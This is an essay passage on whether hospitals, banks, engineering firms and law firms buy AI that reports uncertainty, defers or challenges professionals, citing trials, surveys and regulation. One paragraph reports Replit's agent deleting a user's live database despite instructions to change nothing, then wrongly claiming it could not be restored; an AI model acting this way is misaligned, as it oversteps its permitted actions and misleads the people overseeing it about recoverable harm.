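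Programmers seem to take the comments seriously. In 2024, Umut Cihan and colleagues studied an AI code reviewer at the appliance maker Beko and found that developers resolved 73.8% of its comments. The average time to close a proposed change rose from just under six hours to more than eight, and most developers noticed only a minor improvement in quality. Companies are evidently willing to buy a tool that finds fault with their employees' work, even if it slows the work down. But programmers can test many of the tool's objections by running the code, which a lawyer can't do with a trial strategy.

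## Do hospitals buy AI that states its uncertainty and defers?

Hospitals can check some medical AI against the facts, much as programmers can test code by running it, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis often shows whether the patient in a scan had cancer. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of US hospitals used AI in 2025. Those hospitals used it for an average of about nine of the survey's 16 tasks, which ranged from predicting inpatients' risks to drafting messages to patients.

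### Who chooses, and what they check

The buyer is usually a committee. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and vendors, jointly published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in 2025. It suggests a team that could include executives, clinicians, IT and security staff, compliance experts and people who represent patients.

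Before buying, the team should ask how the vendor tested the tool and looked for bias, what the tool's known limitations are, and whether the vendor will validate it on patients like the hospital's own. After launch, the hospital should keep testing the tool, more often if it influences clinical decisions. The advice doesn't mention calibration or deferral. The closest item, on a monitoring list, is "confidence in AI tool outputs", which could mean the tool's confidence or the staff's.

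In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had checked at least some of it for accuracy, and 79% said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of it after launch, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Two-thirds said they had a special committee or task force that shared responsibility for these evaluations.

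In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% of the 25 health system executives interviewed said they evaluate outside vendors' AI before using it, but the survey can't show how thorough those checks were. Their methods ranged from formal test cases to small pilots. In *Beyond the Pilot* (2026), a survey by Qventus, which sells AI to hospitals, a quarter of respondents had no clear process for benchmarking AI performance. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes strong reviews before launch and much weaker follow-up 18 months later.

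### A purchase in the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) provides the most detailed evidence on how hospitals buy AI. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten regional hospital networks that bought AI to help read chest X-rays and CT scans. The networks' panels included radiologists, radiographers, chest specialists and IT experts.

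Each network received four to nine bids and scored them on criteria such as clinical effectiveness, cost, and environmental and social impact. Most of the winning tools had the highest score for quality. But some panel members doubted they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and some complained of too many documents and too much technical detail. Sixteen suppliers bid, and the ten networks chose only two of them.

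Hospitals then tested the tools on old scans and ran them in "shadow mode", where the AI analyzes new scans without affecting anyone's care. When suppliers trained staff to use the tools, they showed them a bar indicating how confident the AI was in its reading. The hospitals therefore got a display of uncertainty, but Ramsay and colleagues don't mention it among the criteria that the panels scored. Staff had to finish their own reading before looking at the AI's, and the staff's reading took precedence.

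### Does uncertainty make the list?

Other lists of criteria put little or no emphasis on uncertainty. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* describes how one clinic compared six products that outline organs on scans, giving billing four times the weight of transparency and ethics. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), a European interview study, lists eight questions that users want vendors to answer. Joseph Sanford, the chief clinical informatics officer at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, told Qventus that he weighs four factors.

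| Who chose or advised | What they considered | Place of uncertainty or deferral |
|---|---|---|
| NHS networks | Clinical effectiveness, cost, environmental and social impact | Not mentioned as a criterion, though suppliers showed a confidence bar in training |
| Radiotherapy clinic | Billing 20%, data security 20%, integration 15%, transparency and ethics 5%, other criteria 40% | No criterion of its own |
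| European interviewees | Purpose, added value, accuracy, training data, validation, basis for each decision, limitations, misuse | Not among the eight questions |
| Joseph Sanford | Ease of implementation, burden of the problem, upfront cost, return on investment | None |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Testing, local validation, bias, limitations, monitoring | One mention of "confidence" |

A vendor reading the five lists would learn that hospitals care about price and how well a tool fits their systems, but would find no specific request for a tool that indicates when it might be wrong. Five lists are a small sample, though, and a heading such as accuracy or limitations could cover calibration.

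Hospitals may buy or reject a tool based on how well it works with their electronic records system. The chief information officer of AtlantiCare, a New Jersey health system, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *How much influence does the EHR have on digital tool purchasing?* that a tool moves forward if it "integrates seamlessly and supports our goals". Many hospitals use what their records vendor offers. Of those that use AI to write messages to patients, 77% get it only from that vendor, according to Richwine and colleagues. These hospitals would find it hard to insist on better-calibrated AI, and small clinics have even less bargaining power.

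### How deferral works

In the simplest form of deferral, a model estimates the probability that a scan shows disease. The system clears the scan if the probability is below a low cut-off, flags it as diseased if the probability is above a high cut-off, and otherwise sends it to a radiologist to read.

A hospital can set the low cut-off from its costs. If a missed disease costs M and a radiologist's reading costs R, clearing the scan automatically makes sense when pM is less than R, or

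p < R / M.

Suppose a radiologist's reading costs $50 and a missed cancer costs $50,000. The system should clear only scans with less than a 0.1% chance of cancer. Out of 10,000 scans, it might clear 6,000 with an average chance of 0.05%. The hospital would save $300,000 on readings and expect three missed cancers, at a cost of $150,000. This assumes that a radiologist would have caught all three.

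The cut-off depends on the model's calibration, which can fail when patients or equipment differ from those in the training data. If the true cancer rate among the 6,000 cleared scans at another hospital were 0.15%, the system would miss nine cancers at a cost of $450,000, more than reading the scans would have cost. The hospital might not notice for years, since nobody looked at those scans. If a radiologist checked 500 of them at random, they would find less than one cancer on average, whether the true rate was 0.05% or 0.15%.

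*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past scans from five NHS screening services, followed by a trial run on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites. The live data differed enough from the past scans that the system needed a new cut-off. The trial run did not affect anyone's care, so the researchers found the problem before it could harm patients.

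A good deferral system also has to account for how well the human will do, because a scan that is hard for the model may also be hard for the radiologist. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues at Google introduced a method that learns from past cases when to trust the AI's reading and when to trust the clinician's. On old UK mammograms, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers.

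### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on using AI to sort cases comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the AI's analysis to help them decide.

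This cut the number of readings by 44%, from 200 to 112 per 100 mammograms, which implies that about 12 of every 100 mammograms went to two readers.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
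| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial met its aim of showing that the AI method was not appreciably worse on this measure.

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, interprets the extra detections more favorably because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would help settle how much the extra detections benefit women.

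A hospital could not have learned all this from a pilot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts that even in an early analysis of 80,033 women, the difference in detection was still just short of statistical significance. Buyers of mammography AI can rely on a large public trial, unlike buyers of most other professional AI.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in this trial, so the AI did not strictly defer. It sorted mammograms by risk rather than by its own uncertainty, so one that obviously showed cancer would go to two readers. The system worked more like the warnings in the law firm example, which showed lawyers where a check was worth the money.

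Even a successful cut-off needs maintenance, because a software update can change how it sorts scans. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the trial's version of the software with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5% with the newer version. Only about 45% of interval cancers scored 10 with either version, and under the trial's rule the rest would have gone to a single reader.

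### Software that disagrees with a radiologist

Some screening programs have tested using AI to challenge radiologists' decisions. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a case went to a group discussion if the AI's score was above a set level, even when both radiologists had cleared it.

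*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes software used in Germany that has a "safety net". If a radiologist marks a mammogram as normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious, the software prompts the radiologist to look again. This happened about 4,000 times among some 260,000 women. The radiologists agreed to reconsider in roughly a quarter of these cases, which led to about 200 cancer diagnoses.

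This is candor as well as reliability, because the tool disagrees with a conclusion an expert has just reached. The radiologists rejected most of the objections but kept using the software, and they found cancers they would otherwise have missed at that reading. The study was not randomized, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, so it is weaker evidence of overall benefit than the Swedish trial.

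### Note-taking tools

Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, are the AI that hospitals use most, but much less evidence supports them. Richwine and colleagues found them in 73% of US hospitals in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that adoption of note-taking AI grew by 62% in a year, and that more than half of the health systems that could measure the return on their AI said it had at least doubled their money.

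Trials of AI scribes have mostly measured time and stress. In a 2025 randomized trial of 238 doctors at UCLA, Paul Lukac and colleagues compared two scribes with ordinary note-writing. One cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10%, while the other made no significant difference. Doctors using the scribes reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management*, a review, concludes that AI documentation tools reduce work but can invent content, so people have to verify the notes.

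Some buyers test for accuracy. One US hospital group had its leaders act as patients in 15 scripted consultations and scored the notes from four vendors' AI scribes for accuracy, billing quality and readability. A scribe can do well on all three without showing the doctor which parts of a note are doubtful.

An AI scribe that flags its uncertainty might record a dose as "15 or 50 mg, audio unclear". Suppose it saves two minutes per note but flags three passages that each take 20 seconds to check. A doctor who normally skims the note would lose half the time saved, though one who normally checks every line might save time by concentrating on the flagged passages. Hospitals that buy scribes to save time may therefore see the flags as a defect, even though the doctor who signs the note remains responsible for it.

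Errors in notes are also hard to trace. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that patients are often the first to report safety problems but rarely see the AI that hospitals use. Hospitals can check mammogram readings against later cancer diagnoses, but without a similar check on notes, they have little basis for paying more for a better-calibrated scribe.

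### What device rules make vendors disclose

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from ordinary medical information without analyzing medical images or signals, support a professional's decision, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations. Mammography AI can't qualify because it analyzes images. The exemption gives vendors of text-based software a reason to explain its recommendations.

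The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out what such an explanation should contain. Vendors should describe in plain language how they developed the software, what data they used and how the software performed in validation studies. For each patient, the output should also show relevant "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or corrupted data. A doctor might learn, for example, that the software made a recommendation without a recent kidney test. The guidance is not binding, and it doesn't call for a probability that the recommendation is right.

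The FDA's 2026 revision relaxed some of its earlier demands. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the 2022 version called for exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. The new version allows just one in some cases, including a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Software needs good calibration to estimate how probable the alternatives are, but the FDA does not review exempt software before doctors use it. According to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, vendors can also now describe their general approach instead of the detailed logic.

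Joyce and colleagues point out that many note-taking tools fall outside the FDA's authority. The Joint Commission launched a certification for responsible use of AI in 2026, but it is voluntary and covers hospitals, not products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

In the EU, makers of medical devices have to tell users about their devices' performance, remaining risks and limitations. The EU's AI Act also requires instructions for high-risk AI to state its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these AI Act requirements for medical devices and exempting the devices from most of them. Like the FDA's guidance, the EU rules concern a product's general performance more than the uncertainty of its output for a particular patient.

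### Do buyers or regulators create the demand?

Much of the disclosure that hospitals receive is due to regulation. Suppliers had to show that they met medical device rules before bidding for the NHS contracts, and US vendors have a legal incentive to explain their tools' recommendations. But neither the FDA's guidance nor the EU's rules require a tool to defer or to disagree with a doctor.

Buyers have a stronger reason to want deferral when it saves labor. Double reading is expensive and many screening programs are short of radiologists, so a score that safely removes 44% of the readings is worth paying for. A program can also check whether the score works by counting missed cancers. A hospital buying an AI scribe has no comparable count of errors, and every warning adds to the reading it bought the scribe to reduce.

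## What do banks and engineering firms ask of AI?

Banks were using statistical models to approve loans and measure risk decades before chatbots existed. So their regulators have had time to work out how a bank should test a model before trusting it, a practice that bankers call model risk management.

The main US text for banks is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies issued together in April 2026 to replace a 2011 version. It describes three kinds of test, in which staff examine a model's theory and assumptions, compare its output with what later happened, and keep monitoring it for declines in performance.

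Comparing a model's output with outcomes tests its calibration. Suppose a credit model gives each of 10,000 loans a 2% chance of default, so the bank expects about 200 defaults. If 300 borrowers default in an ordinary year, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the bank should adjust or rebuild the model.

### Effective challenge

The agencies also want "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticize a model and get it changed where necessary. These critics need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the bank to make people listen. The 2011 version listed incentives, competence and influence instead, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The old text linked incentives partly to pay, which matters because a reviewer whose bonus depends on launching a model has little reason to look hard for its faults.

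JPMorgan Chase's trading losses in 2012 show why model reviewers need the standing to resist pressure. The bank's investment office wanted a new model for estimating how much its trades could lose, and it pressed the bank's reviewers to approve the model quickly. One of the spreadsheets behind the model mistakenly divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably halved its estimate of volatility. The bank later concluded in its own inquiry that the pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The office lost at least $6.2 billion on bad trades that the model had made look much safer than they were.

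### What supervisors did about generative AI

The April 2026 guidance contains the best-developed US rules for criticizing models, but it leaves out AI agents and generative AI, including chatbots, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. The guidance is also now explicitly optional. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms that no bank will face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The OCC expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

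Bank examiners have filled some of the gap. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that by June 2026 they were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

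In November the OCC (2026) published its own framework for examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a presidential order. The framework suggests more independent validation and closer human oversight where a failure would do more harm. By this logic, a simple program that can move money may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and that some of the older model risk principles "may be instructive". The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person then reviewed, edited and approved it.

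The UK has kept its existing rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, published principles in 2023 that require independent and effective challenge. In October 2025, it discussed with 21 firms how to apply those principles to AI, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025).

Firms at another set of meetings, which the Bank of England (2026) summarized, mostly saw no need yet for detailed AI rules. But several warned that they could not keep validating models in their usual way as generative AI spread. That method relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is impractical for a large language model. They wanted to do more to test, monitor and limit what the whole system does. They also doubted that a person could keep approving each step an AI agent takes.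 Officials seem to share this doubt. Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, think it matters more that someone remains accountable overall.

Under the EU's AI Act, AI that scores people's creditworthiness counts as high risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits and stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. The European Banking Authority compared the Act with existing banking law in November 2025, found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

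### Human critics or candid AI?

Nearly all of this demand is for human critics of AI. The April guidance specifies that "individuals" perform effective challenge, and it never calls for a model to report its own uncertainty. The 2011 version came a little closer by advising that reports with a range of estimates would give decision-makers more information about a model's accuracy and limitations. The agencies left that advice out of the replacement.

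Under EU capital rules, a bank that uses its own estimates of default risk must add a safety margin that grows with the likely size of the error. If the bank estimates a 2% chance of default but could easily be wrong by 0.4 percentage points, it might have to use 2.4% and hold more capital. The bank therefore saves money if it can show that its estimate is more certain. It also has a reason to understate the error, so supervisors have to check. The rule works because a default estimate is a number whose error can be measured, unlike a chatbot's summary of a loan file.

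A bank whose own staff review its models critically may feel less need for a candid tool, but those staff judge the model as a whole. If they find that it overlooks a debt in 2% of the loan files it summarizes, a bank with 5,000 files knows that about 100 summaries are wrong, but not which ones. Loan officers would need warnings on individual summaries to know which to check.

### How laypeople judge financial advice

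Banks also have to consider what their customers will trust. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 US adults to rate advice on everyday decisions such as repaying debt or buying travel insurance. They wrote the advice for each decision in three styles, with identical facts, figures and recommendations. The AI style was impersonal and set out conditions ("if this, then that"). The expert style was measured and authoritative, like a financial planner's, and appealed to general principles. The peer style read like an anecdote from an online forum.

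On seven-point scales, participants rated the expert style 0.24 points higher than the AI style for trust and 0.23 points higher for willingness to follow the advice. Their ratings of how well the two styles acknowledged risk did not differ significantly. They rated the AI style higher than the forum style for acknowledging risk, but trusted the two about equally.

A vendor could therefore gain some trust by rewriting its advice in a planner's voice, without adding caveats. Falsely labeling the advice as a planner's may also help, since participants rated AI-style advice higher in quality when it had a planner's label than when it had no label. The experiment can't show whether caveats earn or lose trust, because it did not vary them separately. The differences were also small, and participants were judging advice to fictional people, with none of their own money at stake.

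### Software, where running the work is a test

Running AI-written code usually takes little effort and often shows whether it works. But if AI helps people write more code, the number of errors can rise even when the error rate stays the same. If 2% of changes go wrong, a developer who goes from 100 changes a month to 200 will cause four errors instead of two, and some may get past the tests.

Many companies also have someone review each change before it goes live. If AI doubles the number of changes and reviewers work no faster, review becomes the bottleneck. A tool that marked the lines where its confidence was low could then be valuable, even though tests are easy to run, because reviewers' time is limited.

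Developers use AI coding tools without trusting them much. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it. The most common complaint, from 66%, was answers that are almost right. The models have improved since then, but the survey suggests that people will adopt a tool they distrust if they can check its work.

Some failures happen before anyone can check the AI's work. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted his live database, even though he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects customers whether or not the agent is candid.

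A software failure can cost far more than any court fine for a fake citation. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers and left an obsolete program on the eighth. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails pointing to the problem before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Warnings from a candid AI tool would not have helped either if staff had ignored them.

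### Work that an engineer signs

A structural engineer can't build a bridge 100 times to measure how often it fails. In the US, a licensed engineer must sign and seal the plans for most public structures, and takes responsibility for them much as a lawyer does for a brief. The evidence on AI in this work comes mainly from ethics opinions and safety rules, which show what engineers should do more than what their firms buy.

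In Case 24-02, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered an engineer who had used AI to help draft design documents and had not checked them thoroughly. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to take proper charge of the work, though it did not object to the use of AI. Like the courts, it called for more checking by the professional.

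Aviation regulators have come closer to asking the AI itself to be candid. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed that a system that explains its output to a user, such as a pilot, should also indicate how reliable that output is. The indication should be based on actual measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty. The paper is early, nonbinding guidance.

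Aircraft buyers have not always paid for this kind of information. Boeing's 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and an alert meant to warn pilots when their readings differed. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional gauge that displayed the angle. More than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert, including the two aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

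False readings from a single sensor contributed to both crashes, though the alert might not have prevented either. Boeing had presented the alert as standard, so the airlines had not knowingly rejected it. But most had decided they didn't need the gauge, which Boeing had told them wasn't necessary for safe flight.

### How the cost of a test changes the value of candor

In the earlier example, a law firm's tool marked ten of its 100 answers as doubtful. The table varies only the cost of testing an answer, so an uncaught error still costs $3,000. The firm always picks the cheapest option.

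| Cost of testing one answer | Lowest total cost without marks | Lowest total cost with marks | Value of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| $30 | $3,000 | $1,650 | $1,350 |
| $130 | $13,000 | $2,650 | $10,350 |
| $1,000 | $13,350 | $11,350 | $2,000 |
| $2,000 | $13,350 | $13,350 | $0 |

If a test costs $1, the firm tests every answer and the marks are worthless. A programmer with automated tests is close to this position, and a software company in it can pay for code that passes. The marks are worth most when testing every answer costs about as much as living with the errors. If a test costs more than $1,200, the firm would not test even an answer marked doubtful, although it could still use the mark as a reason to discard it.

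When errors cost more, candor is worth paying for even if tests are far more expensive. If an uncaught error cost $3 million, as a design flaw in a building might, the marks would save money whenever a test cost between $15,000 and $1.2 million. An independent review of a large design could easily cost that much.

A buyer also has to find out whether the marks are accurate. Suppose a tool marks its answers as 95% certain, but only 90% of them are right. Over 200 answers, the buyer would expect ten errors and find about 20, which is enough to expose the overconfidence. A large software team might collect 200 results in a day, but a bank would have to wait years to see which of its mortgages default. An engineering firm that designs 20 buildings a year would need ten years to complete 200 designs, and many of their flaws might not show until an earthquake. Until then, the firm would have to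 rely on another engineer to review the drawings.

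## Does the firm that buys want the same thing as the professional who uses?

The earlier examples described the law firm as if one person chose the tool, used it and bore the consequences of its errors. In most firms, different people do these things. An IT department or a committee signs the contract, and an associate uses the tool under a filing deadline. The firm wants to protect its reputation and keep its malpractice premium down, while the associate wants to finish and may not enjoy having software flag errors in the draft.

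Suppose the tool flags a passage as doubtful, and an associate would need 15 minutes, worth $75, to check it. If an uncaught error costs the firm $3,000, the firm wants the associate to check any flag with more than a 2.5% chance of revealing one (75 / 3,000). But the associate has to make up the 15 minutes, and might lose only $300 from an error, through a smaller bonus. For the associate, the check is worthwhile only above 25% (75 / 300). The associate would therefore rather switch off the flags between 2.5% and 25%, which the firm would want to see.

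Sometimes the professional has more to lose than the firm. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the court ordered the lawyer who filed the brief to pay but did not penalize his firm. A partner who signs filings may therefore want more warnings from the AI than the associate who drafts the filings.

### How a firm picks a tool and decides to keep it

Procedures vary, but a large firm usually puts a tool through the four stages below.

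| Stage | What the firm finds out | What it learns about candor |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | Where its data goes and who can see it | Nothing |
| Pilot | Whether a small group of staff like the tool and think it saves time | Little, unless someone tests for it |
| Contract | The price and the limits on the vendor's liability | Almost nothing |
| Renewal | How many staff use the tool, and how often | Warnings may count against it, if they put people off |

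A firm could test for candor during the pilot by planting an error in each of 20 drafts and counting how many errors the tool flags. This takes less work than grading open-ended answers because the firm already knows what the tool should find. The firm would also need to include some sound drafts to see how often the tool flags errors that aren't there.

Much of the published research on what companies look for in AI comes from businesses that sell it or invest in it, and there are few independent figures on how highly companies rank accuracy. Better evidence comes from what vendors tell buyers and what buyers then do.

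US state and local governments have tried to make vendors describe their products in a standard way. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public bodies as members, asks vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open questions on topics such as data, testing and performance. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Officials often wanted to use the forms to assess risk before buying, but vendors tended to treat them as marketing or as a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design and evaluation that a buyer would need.

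Vendors must complete the form to join the coalition, which mainly checks that they have answered every question, not that the answers are accurate. The coalition also keeps a registry of completed forms that works as a product catalog. If a vendor wrote "our tool misreads one document in 30," competitors' salespeople could quote it, so vendors are likely to leave such details out. Kuehnert and colleagues still find the forms useful for starting a conversation, as long as testing or an outside evaluation follows.

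### When the cheaper model wins

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated why US companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They concluded that companies choose these models for their low cost, the freedom to customize them, and performance close to that of the best models. The committees' Republican chairs want a national effort to build American alternatives, so they had some reason to stress the Chinese models' appeal.

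The companies' own accounts support them, though. Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. They therefore can't hold a developer to a promise of accuracy, but they may not have given up much, since American vendors' standard contracts promise so little.

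Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Coinbase's chief executive said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Chinese models. DoorDash's technology chief said that giving "lower-level work" to one of these models had also improved quality.

Whether the gap matters depends on how much an error costs. The table is based on those two prices and the assumption that the more expensive model makes fewer errors. Most of the tokens used to produce the memo are reasoning that the lawyer never sees.

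| | Legal memo | Customer-service reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra cost of the expensive model | $4.91 | $0.049 |
| Cost of an error | $3,000 | $3 |
| Improvement needed to justify the extra cost | One fewer error in 611 memos | One fewer error in 61 replies |

A law firm should hardly notice the difference in price. A company that sent 80,000 such replies a day would pay about $1.4 million more a year for the expensive model, and might reasonably accept a few more mistakes instead. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, reports that the companies use Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The investigation is good evidence that companies weigh price against assurance in that kind of work, but weak evidence of how a hospital or law firm chooses.

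The committees also warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, some buyers don't know how much assurance they are giving up for the lower price.

### Lawyers with no purchasing department

A solo practitioner is both the buyer and the user, so the two roles' interests can't conflict. But they have no IT department to run a pilot and may have nobody else to read a draft.

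Pfefferkorn identified 129 firms and government offices responsible for the errors in the 114 US court cases she analyzed. Half were solo practices and 40% had two to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000. The great majority of US law firms are small, so these shares don't prove that small-firm lawyers are more careless. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. Some of the plaintiffs' lawyers probably faced larger firms with staff to look up every citation, which would make small firms more likely to get caught.

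Only 34 of the 114 cases named a tool, and half of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Westlaw's AI tools came up in six, Claude in five and LexisNexis's tools in three. Pfefferkorn points out that lawyers in small offices have heavy caseloads and little support, so a tool that promises to save time must seem like "a godsend". Many of them had not understood that AI could make things up. The argument for a market in candid AI depends on users bearing the full consequences of their errors. These lawyers do, but they often use the same assistant as everyone else.

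### A free tool that went straight to doctors

OpenEvidence offers its chatbot directly to doctors rather than through their institutions. The chatbot answers medical questions from journals and other research, links to its sources, and is free to verified US doctors. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. About half of the 270 million queries in that study concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment.

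"We treated physicians like consumers", OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, told the New York Times in an article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *Have a thorny medical question?*. When executives at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, met the company in 2025, they learned that a third of their 9,000 doctors already used its app regularly. Mount Sinai later agreed to link to the app from its patient records, without giving the company access to the data in them. In December 2026 OpenEvidence offered to integrate its platform into any US hospital's records system for free, so neither the doctor nor the hospital has to pay (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

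OpenEvidence argues that this popularity proves quality. In a press release about a Stanford-Harvard study of 101 doctors, it reported that the group free to use any tool chose its app for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside AI tools together for 19.8%. It concluded that a tool can earn doctors' daily use only "one accurate answer at a time". But doctors can reward only the accuracy they can see. They can tell at once that a tool is fast and free, while they may never find out that a plausible answer was wrong.

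Independent tests are mostly favorable. The New York Times article mentions studies, including one from the Mayo Clinic, that found the app's answers generally accurate and based on evidence. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 peer-reviewed evaluations by January 2026, and they varied widely.

Two announcements on 8 September 2026 show how much the choice of test matters. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reported a score of 100% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) described a study of the app's mistakes about medications, including a dangerously high dose and misread research. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has one right answer, so a perfect score doesn't rule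 out such mistakes.

OpenEvidence has also added features that make it more candid. It lists the most likely diagnoses, then others that would be dangerous to miss. In July 2026 it introduced EvidenceGrade, which rates the research behind an answer using GRADE, a standard framework for judging medical evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The rating could alert doctors to the weakness of a 20-patient trial, which an accurate citation alone would not do. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, writes that the app gives no answer when the research is inconclusive. If so, doctors use the app even though it sometimes declines to answer.

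These features suggest that an AI product can be candid before any buyer will pay for candor. But EvidenceGrade rates the research, not the app's interpretation of it, so a strong trial that the app has misinterpreted could still get a high grade.

### Who pays for the free answers?

OpenEvidence shows ads, many of them from drug companies, in the few seconds before an answer appears. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimated that OpenEvidence's annualized revenue rose from $7.9 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million at the end of 2025.

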